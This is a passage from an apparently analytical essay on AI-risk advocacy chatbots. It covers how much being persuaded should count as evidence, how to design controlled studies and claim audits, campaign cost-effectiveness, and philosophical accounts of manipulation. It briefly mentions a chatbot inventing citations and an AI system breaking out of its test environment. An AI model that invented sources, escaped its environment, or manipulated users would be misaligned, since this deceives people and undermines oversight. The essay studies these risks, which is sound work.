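|---|---|---|---|
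| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |

How much being persuaded should change someone's estimate that a claim is true depends on the ratio between the chatbot's success rates for true and false claims. If her estimate starts at 20%, a chatbot that succeeds with 90% of all claims, true or false, leaves it at 20%. One that succeeds with 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones raises it to 43%. A campaign that makes its chatbot more persuasive may therefore make its visitors' agreement weaker evidence, if the success rate for false claims rises proportionally more than the rate for true ones.

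The last question in Jones and colleagues' first experiment suggests what real rates might be. Success rates were 76% for right answers and 82% for wrong ones. Taking those rates at face value, someone who starts out 20% confident in a claim should end at 19%. But the difference between the rates could be due to chance, so she should stay at 20%.

Each additional person the chatbot persuades adds very little evidence that its claim is true, because they all heard much the same arguments from the same prompt. Suppose the ratio is 60 to 50 and ten friends all say that the chatbot persuaded them. Applying that ratio once for each friend would raise a 20% estimate to 61%, but this treats their reactions as independent. If a central argument has a flaw that is hard to spot, it will mislead all ten. An operator who has persuaded 10,000 people should not be more confident of being right because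 of that number.

### Assessing the arguments

The visitor can justify a much larger change by examining the arguments herself. They contain more information than the fact that they convinced her, which is all she has used so far. Suppose the chatbot tells her that an AI system broke out of its test environment, and she confirms it in the developer's report. If she judges that such an incident is four times as likely in a world where advanced AI will be hard to control as in one where it won't, she can go from 20% to 50%. Someone else might put the ratio at four to three and go only to 25%, but the two of them could at least discuss why their ratios differ.

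Once she has done this, the fact that the chatbot persuaded her gives her almost no further evidence, because it persuaded her with what she has already considered. If she finds the report doesn't support the chatbot's description, she can go back to 20% or lower, even if the argument still seems compelling to her.

She must also allow for how the chatbot chose its examples. A chatbot told to argue that AI is dangerous will look for alarming incidents and probably find some, whether or not AI is dangerous overall. Each incident is therefore weaker evidence than if she had come across it by chance. She could ask the chatbot for the best evidence against its position, or read someone who disagrees with it.

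The visitor needs some check that doesn't come from the chatbot, such as a source she has opened or a critic she has read, because thinking hard about what the chatbot said isn't enough. Jones and colleagues' students had to give a reason for each final answer, but they were no more accurate than before.

### Why AI risk is harder to check

Researchers could study conspiracy theories because we know whether most of them are true. When Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker search the web for evidence on the theories, it classified 91% of them as false. Nobody can check the claim that advanced AI will cause human extinction in this way, because it is about the future. Visitors also can't get the kind of feedback that taught students to distrust a bad adviser, since they may wait decades to find out whether the chatbot was right.

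Expert disagreement also makes the instruction to be accurate less effective. The instruction worked against conspiracy theories because a model that kept to the facts soon had few arguments left for them, and sometimes argued against them instead. But a model can argue at length that AI is or isn't a serious danger without saying anything false. One chatbot can alarm a visitor by quoting Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, and another can reassure him by quoting the 5% from the survey of AI researchers. If each chatbot makes twenty accurate statements like these, all supporting its own side, a fact-checker will find no errors in either.

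The instruction would still rule out invented papers and false figures, which is a good reason to use it. But we shouldn't expect it to make a chatbot more persuasive when arguing for the right side of a dispute in which both sides have plenty of true things to say. This also applies to a chatbot an AI company might build to calm people down.

Visitors can check some parts of the argument more easily than its conclusion, such as whether an incident happened, what a survey asked, or what a proposed law would do. On these points, a chatbot that keeps to accurate statements probably does work better for true claims. Visitors have the least protection from a bad argument when the chatbot moves from such facts to a forecast about much more powerful systems.

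### Training models to be right but not persuasive

Developers could try to build models that are good at being correct and poor at persuading people of anything false. Training on people's ratings works against this, even if the raters are philosophers, because the model learns to write what they find convincing.

One proposal is to train the model on questions with provable answers and penalise it whenever it gives a wrong answer that people approve of. This might make the model worse at making errors sound plausible. Developers would hope that the effect carried over to questions without a provable answer, such as whether AI will escape human control.

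That hope is the weak point of the proposal. The model might learn to be careful only in mathematics and other subjects where people can catch its mistakes, and stay just as persuasive elsewhere. Testing whether the habit had carried over to disputed questions would require knowing the answers to them. Developers could partly test this by keeping the answers to some checkable questions out of the training process, preferably in subjects unlike those used for training, and measuring how often people believed the model's mistakes. Forecasts that can be checked within a year would be useful for this because, like many claims about AI risk, they concern the future.

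GPT-5.2's behaviour is encouraging because it shows that a widely used model can resist instructions to mislead. However, it did so on theories that almost every reliable source rejects. If an operator told such a model to argue that AI will probably cause human extinction, or that it certainly won't, there would be no settled view for it to rely on. The developers would have to decide whether it should argue the operator's side, refuse, or tell the visitor that experts disagree. A model that told visitors that experts disagree would be little use as an advocate, though it might be more useful to the visitors.

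## How to test an advocacy chatbot

To find out whether a chatbot informs its visitors or only alarms them, an operator needs a control group and questions with right and wrong answers, both of which Samin's 24 ratings lacked. Most of the design can come from published experiments on politics and conspiracy theories. The operator would recruit paid participants, ask what they believe and know, randomly assign each to one of five groups, and then ask the same questions again.

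### Five groups

| Group | What comparing it with the advocacy chatbot isolates |
|---|---|
| Advocacy chatbot | |
| Same model on an unrelated topic, such as cooking | The total effect of the persuasive conversation |
| Static text with the same arguments | What conversation adds to the arguments |
| Balanced chatbot that presents both sides | What taking a side adds to discussing the subject |
| Same model arguing that the risk is overstated | Whether the method works as well for the opposite conclusion |

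The usual control is a conversation about an unrelated topic, but ten minutes of thinking about AI and extinction might worry people whatever the chatbot says. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, therefore compared a chatbot that argued for a moderate position on American aid to Ukraine with a neutral chatbot on the same subject. But the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their original opinion, which could keep opinions from changing and make the other chatbot look more persuasive than it was. A balanced chatbot should give the best case for each side and have no goal for what the participant ends up believing.

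In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter gave one group a written list of the arguments his chatbot used. Reading the list moved people towards the middle of the scale about as well as the chatbot did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation had a clear advantage, so an operator can't assume either result. The comparison text should take about as long to read as the conversation lasts. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some participants watched a video of a person arguing, while others could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. The videos for two of the topics lasted 30 and 43 seconds, so any difference between those groups could come from the extra time.

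The chatbot that argues the other side has to be a fair opponent. If someone who believes in the danger wrote 200,000 words of context for the advocacy chatbot, a sceptic should write something comparable for the opposing chatbot. The operator should also check that the model argues the side it was given, since GPT-5.2 often did not in the conspiracy experiments. Both chatbots also need participants whose beliefs can move in either direction, so the operator could limit this one comparison to people who rate their belief between 25 and 75, as Costello and colleagues did.

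Randomly assigning visitors to a chatbot doesn't show which part of the conversation persuaded them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They will write different things and get different replies. If visitors who discussed shutdown changed their views more than those who discussed jobs, the two groups may have been different kinds of people to begin with. An operator who wants to compare two arguments has to assign the arguments at random as well.

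### What to ask before and after

**Attitude shift.** Hackenburg and colleagues averaged each person's agreement with three statements, which is a steadier measure than agreement with one. The statements here should ask separately about extinction and nearer harms, since a chatbot may affect views on only one of these. The operator should also count how many people cross the midpoint. A reviewer of the voter study noted that a person who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little (the journal published the reviews as *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*).

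**Understanding.** Participants write down the strongest argument that AI risk is serious and the strongest argument that people overstate it. Two graders, one from each camp, score the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Asking people how much they learned is easier but nearly useless as a measure of understanding. In the first petition experiment, the chatbot versions from which people said they learned more also tended to shift attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. In the experiments with human persuaders, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

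**Calibration.** People are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. The operator can ask people ten factual questions and how confident they are in each answer. One question might be what probability of extinction the median researcher gave in the 2023 survey (5%). *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) reports on a study that measured political knowledge and confidence separately before and after a chatbot conversation, which can show when confidence rises but knowledge doesn't.

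The choice of questions can easily bias this measure. If all ten true answers are alarming, anyone the chatbot has frightened will score well by guessing the most alarming answer. About half the questions should have answers that are less alarming than most people expect, and the operator should report whether wrong answers tend to be too alarming or too reassuring. Whoever writes the questions should keep them from whoever writes the prompt, or the chatbot will teach people the answers to those particular questions.

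A study can measure whether people take a real action. Signing a petition works well if the study counts only people who complete every step. Walter let participants copy a message addressed to their representative in Congress, with versions supporting more aid to Ukraine, less aid or a middle course. Offering several positions was fair, but so few people clicked that he couldn't compare the groups. If 2% of a control group acts, a study with 390 people per group could reliably detect an increase only if the chatbot at least tripled that share.

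The operator repeats the attitude, understanding and factual questions in a survey a month later. Among Walter's participants, 70.1% returned for this follow-up, after an average of 29 days.

### Auditing what the chatbot said

The participants' answers can't show whether the chatbot told them the truth, so someone has to check its claims. At least two people should do this, one who thinks extinction from AI is a serious possibility and one who thinks it far-fetched. They should see each claim without the rest of the conversation, so that the side the chatbot is arguing doesn't influence their judgment.

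Testers first need a written rule for what counts as a factual claim. A reviewer of the voter study asked whether the claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively is a fact or an opinion. "AI companies are behaving recklessly" raises the same problem. Costello and colleagues kept only specific claims that someone could verify, and recorded which side each claim supported. Testers of an advocacy chatbot also need to record the side, because ten errors that all exaggerate the danger are worse than ten errors of which some exaggerate it and others understate it.

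For every citation, the checkers look up the source to see whether it exists, contains the figure or quotation, and is represented fairly by the chatbot. The citation titotal discovered would have failed the second check, because its source exists but doesn't contain the cited material. Each checker also names the most important fact that a conversation left out, to catch misleading omissions.

If the two checkers disagree about a claim, the claim is disputed, and the chatbot should have said so. The operator shouldn't bring in a third person to break the tie.

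Checking 300 claims, each from a different conversation, is enough for a useful estimate. If 10% are false, the chatbot's overall rate of false claims is probably between about 7% and 13%. If the checkers open 300 citations and find none invented, the overall rate of invented citations is probably below 1%.

A language model can check many more claims than people can, but people have to test it first. Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages from their experiments on British politics, and the average of their accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. That is good agreement, but the correlation would be the same if the model scored every claim ten points too generously. The model might also judge claims about AI badly even if it judges claims about hospitals well.

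### How many people

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference the study should be able to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. The 1.96 gives the study a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when the two groups don't really differ. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

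With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a five-point difference requires about 390 people per group (2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25). Detecting a difference half that size requires four times as many people.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points, a cautious guess at the total shift | 390 |
| 2.9 points, the advantage of conversation over text with GPT-4o | 1,170 |
| 2 points, what remains if 40% of a 5-point shift survives a month | 2,450 |

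A study with 390 people per group can detect that the chatbot has an effect, but it will probably miss an advantage of realistic size over the static text. It will also provide little evidence of how long any effect lasts. If 30% of participants don't return after a month, each group must start with 3,500 people to end with 2,450.

Only the advocacy group and the unrelated-topic group need to be that large, for a total of 7,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to the people their persuaders addressed. At that rate, twenty minutes each would cost £28,000, before follow-up payments and the recruitment website's fees. A small campaign could measure only the immediate effects, but then it shouldn't claim that they last.

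Adjusting for each person's first answer reduces the number of people needed, because much of the spread in final opinions was there from the start. If first and final answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. A pilot with a hundred people would give a rough estimate of the correlation. The reduction will probably be smaller if final opinions are measured a month later, because they will have had time to drift.

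Finding out which arguments suit which visitors, as Samin hopes to, takes far more people. With two equal groups, such as men and women, detecting a five-point difference between their attitude shifts takes four times the sample needed to detect a five-point shift overall. Such differences can also easily appear by chance. In one set of 12 tests, *Just the Facts* (2026) looked for characteristics that made people easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, and only the result for gender remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

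### Running the study

Before recruiting anyone, the operator should preregister the study by publishing the groups, the questions, the main comparisons and the rules for excluding people. Five groups and five outcomes allow dozens of comparisons, and one or two will look impressive by chance. Even careful researchers do not preregister everything. Costello and colleagues did not separately preregister their experiment with the instruction to be accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the survey they ran five to ten months later. Both teams disclose this, but these are among the results an operator would most like to rely on.

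Participants who leave can bias the comparison. If sceptics close the advocacy chatbot in irritation while sceptics in the cooking group stay to the end, the advocacy group will look more worried even if no one changed their mind. In the experiments with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after being matched with a partner, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how large the AI's advantage would be under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and some advantage remained. For the earlier experiments on British politics, they replaced missing final answers with participants' first answers, which assumes their views had not changed.

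An operator should do both, and should ask people who abandon the chat to answer the final questions anyway. The operator should also record where in the chat they left, because if paid participants give up after the second reply, unpaid visitors will probably leave sooner.

Some participants will guess that the researchers want them to become more worried, and will answer accordingly. Walter made his follow-up look like an unrelated study by using another researcher's account name, a new design and extra questions on other subjects. The operator can do the same, and can also mix questions about AI with others in the first survey. The operator should record participants' initial opinions before anyone learns which group they are in. Walter had to tell one group in advance that they would be talking to a person, and before the conversation began, that group already felt differently from the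 others about people who disagreed with them.

Real visitors may know who runs the chatbot and why. To measure how much this matters, the operator can give this information to a random half of the participants assigned to the advocacy chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a similar design, in which some people got no warning before the conversation, some got a general warning, and some got the general warning and were also told the chatbot's specific motives.

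After the study, researchers should tell participants how it tried to influence them. Costello and colleagues warned people on the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and corrected the false claims afterwards. In a study on AI risk, participants who heard that the danger is overstated need a debriefing as much as those who heard that it is grave. Researchers can't give them a correct answer about how serious the risk is, so they should describe the range of expert views. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) is a useful model because it described research on political bias in AI as "ongoing and inconclusive" in its debriefing.

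A full debriefing on the first day will probably weaken any effect the follow-up survey measures. The operator could correct specific false claims immediately and give everyone the summary of expert views after the second survey. This is defensible only if the chatbots have instructions to be accurate and the consent form says that participants may hear only one side.

### What should stop a launch

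| Result | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Concern, understanding and factual accuracy all rise | The chatbot informs people and persuades them | Launch |
| Concern rises and factual accuracy falls | It misleads people | Stop |
| Concern rises, but understanding and accuracy don't | It only moves people | Stop, rewrite and test again |
| The opposing chatbot moves people just as far | Being persuaded is no evidence of being right | Stop, and consider the balanced chatbot |
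| The static text does as well on every measure | Conversation adds nothing | Publish the text |
| Understanding and accuracy rise, but concern doesn't | It informs people without persuading them | Launch it as an educational tool |

The clearest reason to stop is that the chatbot makes participants' beliefs less accurate. Suppose participants who talked about cooking think the median researcher puts the chance of extinction at 15%, while those who talked to the advocacy chatbot think the median researcher puts it at 40%. The second group is more worried partly because it is wrong about what researchers believe. The operator should also stop if the audit finds invented sources, even when participants' answers look good, because each invented source will mislead some visitors.

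If a chatbot arguing the opposite side persuades people equally well, the meaning of that result is more debatable, because two honest chatbots might move people equally far on a question with good arguments on both sides. But in that case, a balanced chatbot could give visitors the same arguments without pushing them to one side.

The operator also needs to define "equal". Each attitude shift is measured against the unrelated-topic group, so errors in that group count twice when the operator compares the two shifts. With 390 people per group, the margin of error for that comparison is about six points. If a chatbot moved people ten points towards concern and a rival moved them five points away, the sizes of the two shifts would be statistically indistinguishable. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 1,600 people per group.

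The operator should therefore launch the advocacy chatbot only if it shows a clear advantage, not if the study was too small to tell whether there was a difference. Even a clear advantage would be weak evidence about AI risk itself, since the sceptic may have written a worse prompt.

The preregistration should state these rules with specific numbers, and someone with no stake in the chatbot should apply them. The results hold only for the version tested. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while participants were still taking part in Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment. If a supplier replaces the model after launch, the operator should at least repeat the audit.

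## Estimating the expected value of a campaign

Suppose a chatbot has passed its tests and a donor offers $10,000 to advertise it. Whether this is a good use of the money depends on how many people the advertisements reach, what share of them start a conversation, how far the conversation shifts their opinions, how much of the shift lasts, how likely they are to act on it, how likely their action is to change policy, and how much good the policy does. The donor multiplies her estimates of these quantities together, so if she overestimates any one of them tenfold, her answer is ten times too high.

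### From $10,000 to a change of opinion

| Link | Assumption | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | $0.10 a click | 100,000 clicks | The lowest price Samin's fund reports, from before it had a chatbot |
| Conversation | 5% of clicks | 5,000 conversations | Guess |
| Attitude shift | 8 points each | 40,000 points | Guess, a little below the average for British politics |
| Durability | 40% | 16,000 points | Measured after a month, for British politics |

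On these assumptions, the campaign pays $62.50 for every 100 points of change that last a month.

This leaves out the cost of running the model. Zhongren Chen of Yale University and his colleagues paid about $0.05 per conversation for the chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. At that price, 5,000 conversations would cost $250. But Samin's chatbot has to process 290,000 tokens of context for every reply. If we assume that a supplier charges $1 per million tokens and that a conversation has seven replies, each conversation would cost about $2, and 5,000 would cost roughly $10,000, as much as the advertising. Suppliers often give large discounts for text that a model processes repeatedly, so the actual cost may be much lower.

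### Why 100 points are not one convert

The 100 points that $62.50 buys are the sum of small changes across many people, not one person's move from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The 5,000 people in the example keep an average of 3.2 points each, so someone who rated her agreement at 20 now rates it at about 23 and still disagrees.

How many people change sides depends on where they started. If their first ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved by 3.2 points, 160 people would cross the midpoint. They would all have started just below 50 and ended just above it, so a slightly unfavourable news story could move them back. If the visitors were all either firm sceptics or already worried, nobody would cross.

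The effects on the two measures can also fade at different rates. In Chen's first experiment, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. After five weeks, it retained 57% of its effect on the average of three five-point ratings, but less than half of its effect on the share of people who supported the policy. A donor who wants supporters should therefore count them in the follow-up survey, instead of estimating their number from the change in the average rating.

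### Varying the weakest inputs

| Change to the example | Cost per 100 lasting points |
|---|---|
| None | $62.50 |
| Clicks cost $0.50 | $312.50 |
| 1% of clicks lead to a conversation | $312.50 |
| The shift is 2 points | $250 |
| 15% of the shift remains | $167 |
| All four of these | $16,667 |
| Clicks cost $0.10, 10% converse, the shift is 12 points and half of it remains | $17 |

The least favourable case costs a thousand times as much as the most favourable, though no single assumption is absurd. AIGSI and AISGF say their clicks always cost less than $0.50. About 15% of the AI's effect remained when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months. The more favourable figure is one half, from David Rand, a senior author on the studies of voters and British politics. He told AFP, in a story carried by Vanguard, that about half the effect persisted for a month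 in Britain.

Samin's fund has not published the share of its clicks that lead to a conversation, but Chen and colleagues measured it for their chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertising with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, and 55 people typed at least one message to the chatbot. That is 8.5% of clicks, which is higher than the rate assumed in the example, but each click cost $0.31. With their conversation rate and cost per click, the cost per 100 lasting points would be about $113.

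However, one message is much less than the several minutes of conversation in the experiments that found shifts of eight points or more. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) also reports that the researchers who ran the British experiments expect psychological limits on how far people will move. So a campaign probably can't make up for a shortage of willing visitors by continuing to make its chatbot more persuasive.

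### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues' preprint also estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Hedrih gives $48 to $75 for the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. These figures are the cost of one additional person who says they support a policy, so they don't measure the same thing as the $62.50, although the amounts are similar. The researchers sometimes call these people "votes", but nobody checked how anyone voted.

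They started from experiments in which the chatbot and a video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive. In the first, each raised support by about five percentage points five weeks later, so 100 conversations would produce five additional supporters. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per additional supporter |
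|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video, YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The last row needed a further assumption. People watch a video more attentively in a survey than while waiting for a different video to start. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also used practitioners' estimate of $50 per 1,000 views, although Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

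They made no such reduction for the chatbot. They assumed that people who came from an advertisement would be as persuadable as the paid Prolific participants, but acknowledge that this may be too generous because the Prolific participants engaged with the chatbot more. Hedrih adds that people may trust a chatbot more when they use it in a scientific study.

If we use the experts' median answer instead, the video costs about $7 per additional supporter. The chatbot is then seven to ten times as expensive, even if we assume its effect is as large in real life as in the survey. The study shows that the comparison depends mostly on how much of each effect persists outside a survey. The researchers had 12 opinions about this for videos and no data for chatbots, so the study doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

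Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale, because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot but can't skip some advertisements. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, so persuading 5% of them would add only 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and add 21,000 supporters, even at the 1% rate.

Meta is a less clear case. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations with at least two messages from the user. The researchers estimate that the campaign would add 57,000 supporters if 130 million American adults responded at the same rate. Among the 42 million people YouTube could reach in a month, it would add about 19,000, close to the YouTube figure. But the response rate would probably fall in a larger campaign, because the keenest people are the easiest to find. Chen and colleagues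 also warn that other organisations may get fewer replies than the university that ran their advertisements.

### From opinion to action and policy

It is better for a donor to estimate action directly than to multiply attitude shifts by a rate of action, because in the petition experiments the conversations that shifted opinion most did not produce the most signatures. In the first of those experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. If real visitors show 14% of that effect, the figure experts guessed for videos, 5,000 conversations would produce about 90 additional signatures at $111 each.

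Estimating the effect of signatures on policy requires a much larger guess. Suppose 100,000 additional signatures would raise the chance of a new safety law by one percentage point, and each signature contributes equally. Ninety signatures would then raise that chance by about nine in a million, and the campaign would break even if the law were worth $1.1 billion to society. That is a plausible value for a law that might prevent a serious accident. But if 100,000 signatures would raise the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the law would have to be worth $11 billion.

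Signatures don't contribute equally, either. Ninety signatures spread across the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives average about one for every five districts, and no member will notice them. If the same 90 people all wrote to one member, they might get a meeting with her staff.

### Adding the harms

A donor also has to subtract any harm the campaign might cause, such as annoying people and making them less sympathetic. The average shift in an experiment already includes participants whom the chatbot pushed away, but it leaves out people who never talked to it. In the example, 95,000 people clicked the advertisement and left without a conversation. If each of them became just 0.17 points less sympathetic and stayed that way, they would cancel the entire gain of 16,000 points. The advertisement might instead make them more sympathetic by the same amount, which would double the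 gain. An operator would need an enormous survey to tell which had happened.

Larger reactions are easier to study. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study in which people in the United States and Britain imagined being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with on an issue. In one version a human campaigner tried to change their minds, and in another an AI chatbot did. A campaign could run the same comparison with its own audience, though people may react differently to a real message.

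A campaign can also gain supporters and still lose ground if concern about AI becomes partisan, because a law usually needs votes from more than one party. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #189* that opponents seemed to be attacking anyone associated with AI safety to create negative polarisation, in which people reject a view because they dislike those who hold it. He is sympathetic to AI safety and was guessing at his opponents' motives. But if he is right, a chatbot that pesters people or invents evidence would give those opponents more to attack.

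The damage from an exposed error would also fall on people who had no part in the campaign. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a journalist finds invented sources, and that the resulting distrust cancels the benefit of $100,000 of other organisations' outreach. The expected loss, which wouldn't appear in the operator's accounts, is $5,000, or half the advertising budget.

A campaign that succeeds in raising concern can still do harm. People who have just become worried may support any bill with "AI safety" in its title, including one that burdens small companies and exempts the most capable systems. The advocate may also be wrong about the danger, in which case a more persuasive chatbot does more harm, because it helps to win restrictions that delay useful products or take attention from a more serious problem.

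### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the probability that the campaign does good worth *V*. Otherwise it does harm worth *H*. Its expected value is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is greater than zero when *p*(*V* + *H*) is greater than *H*, so the campaign is worth running only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*)

If a campaign's possible harm is as large as its possible benefit, the donor must think the benefit is more than 50% likely for the expected value to be positive. If the benefit is three times as large as the harm, a probability above 25% is enough.

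Suppose *V* is $300,000, *H* is $100,000 and the campaign costs $10,000 whether or not it succeeds. Adding the cost to the harm in the numerator raises the threshold from 25% to 27.5%. The donor thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is serious enough to justify a good law, and a 70% chance that the law people end up supporting is a good one. If these are independent, the probability of both is 42%, which is above the threshold, and the campaign's expected value is $58,000.

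A critic accepts all of this except the harm, which he estimates at $300,000 because he expects a bad law to be hard to repeal. With that figure, his threshold is about 52%, and the same campaign has an expected loss of $58,000. Because the two disagree only about the harm, arguing about how persuasive the chatbot is would not settle their disagreement.

The formula also assumes that the campaign does either good or harm, but a $10,000 campaign will most likely do neither. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no effect, and the donor's original figures apply to the other 10%. The expected benefit is then $12,600 and the expected harm $5,800. The difference of $6,800 is less than the campaign's cost, so she should keep her money, even though the campaign passed the test above.

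### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Someone who fears human extinction will find $300,000 far too low. About eight billion people are alive, so if the campaign lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, at $1,250 each. If we also count a trillion people who might live in the future, it saves about a thousand more, and the cost falls to roughly $10 a life. The donor can make almost any project look worth funding this way, because she can always imagine a future large enough to outweigh a small probability.

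Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if you multiply the reward by any fixed nonzero probability that he is honest, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

The tiny number in the calculation is the probability that this particular $10,000 makes the difference, and it stays tiny even if the danger is great. Many people who worry about AI would call the comparison unfair because they don't consider the danger improbable, but the comparison doesn't assume that it is.

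An action can be worth taking even if it is very unlikely to make a difference. One vote almost never decides an election, yet it can be reasonable to vote in case it does. We can estimate how often that happens from the records of thousands of elections, but we have no records that would show whether a campaign reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion, reduces it by one in a trillion, or increases it.

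Most importantly, a campaign that might help to prevent extinction might also make it slightly more likely, for example by discrediting better advocates just before an important vote. The enormous stakes then apply to both *H* and *V*, and multiplying both by a million leaves *H* / (*H* + *V*) unchanged. The cost of the campaign and the 90% chance that it has no effect no longer matter, but the donor still has to judge whether it is more likely to help or to hurt. If she thinks it has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and a slightly higher chance of causing it, then by the same arithmetic, she should not fund it.

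Enormous stakes can also be used to justify campaigns against regulation. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases can count everyone who would die during a delay and conclude that almost any spending against regulation is justified. A donor who compares many speculative projects should also be suspicious of the one with the highest estimated value, because it is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

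### Other ways to spend the money

AIGSI and AISGF write that they are convinced their work is "literally the most effective way to spend money right now". To support that, they would have to show that $10,000 given to them reduces the risk of extinction more than $10,000 given to another project working on the same danger, since the stakes are the same for all of them. Their fundraising page has no such comparison. Nobody there draws a salary, which is an advantage because donations go to things like advertising, running the model and copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for influential people. But the unpaid staff could be doing something else for the cause, and an estimate of the campaign's value should subtract what that other work would have achieved.

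**Human explainers.** At $25 an hour, $10,000 pays for 400 hours, or 1,200 conversations if each explainer manages three an hour. If each conversation produces a shift of seven points, about what professional canvassers achieved in writing, and 40% of that shift lasts, the cost is about $300 per 100 lasting points. The chatbot costs just over a fifth as much in the original example, but about the same if only 1% of clicks lead to a conversation. Explainers can also approach people who would never click on an advertisement, and can report which of their arguments people found weak.

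**Videos.** At $50 per 1,000 views, $10,000 buys 200,000 views. In Chen's calculation, this adds 100 supporters using the lowest expert answer and 1,400 using the median. Spending the same amount on Meta advertisements for the chatbot adds about 136. These figures are for college tuition, and nobody knows whether they hold for AI risk. One reason to prefer the lower video estimate is that research found only a very small shift in public opinion the day after televised debates, according to Sarah Stein Lubrano, who wrote a book about changing people's minds on politics, in The New Republic's *What Actually Changes People’s Minds About Politics* (2026). A debate presents both sides, so we might expect a one-sided video to do better. A video also has a practical advantage over a chatbot, because critics can check the whole script before anyone sees it.

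**Briefings for officials.** If preparing and holding a briefing costs $250, the money pays for 40. In the example with signatures, the chatbot raised the chance of a new law by about nine in a million. Forty briefings would do as well if each had about a one in four million chance of causing the law to pass. This target is low because it rests on the guess that 100,000 signatures add only one percentage point to the chance of a new law. A briefing achieves nothing if the official already knows what it covers, and a convinced official may still do nothing until voters care. In that case, some public outreach would make the briefings more valuable.

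The donor could pay for a small trial before she decides. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 to find out what share of clicks led to a conversation. In a trial of that size, she could ask the operator to record how many visitors stay for several replies. If almost none do, she would still have $9,800 for explainers, videos or briefings.

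## Consent, disclosure and manipulation

A visitor who forms a true belief by talking to an AI-risk chatbot can still have grounds to complain about how she was persuaded. For example, the operator may have hidden who ran the site, or the chatbot may have claimed to be undecided while steering her. Neither a before-and-after survey nor an audit of the chatbot's claims would detect these problems.

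### Three accounts of manipulation

Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. According to the first, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. A subliminal message does this, because nobody can weigh a message they don't know they have seen. Hardly anything a chatbot writes would count, since the visitor reads every word. The account also misses some clear cases of manipulation. A swindler who shows his victim forged financial records wants her to reason carefully, because the false figures will lead her to the conclusion he wants.

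Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or attention to the wrong thing. In Noggle's version, this counts as trickery only if the manipulator regards it as a mistake, so an operator who sincerely thinks everyone should be terrified of AI would not be tricking people by terrifying them. That seems too generous to sincere people with bad judgement, though it explains why we blame a cynical fearmonger more than a frightened one.

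Manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of a threat. Nagging, inducing guilt and withdrawing approval all work by making it unpleasant to say no.

### Five tactics an advocacy chatbot might use

Samin's site asks visitors for their age and profession. If a nurse gets an example about hospital software, the chatbot has picked something she can judge better than most people. It would be different if the operator had learned that people over sixty are easier to persuade when a message mentions grandchildren, and used her age to decide whether to mention them. The operator can ask whether an argument would still work if the visitor knew why the chatbot had chosen it. The hospital example would still work, but mentioning grandchildren probably wouldn't.

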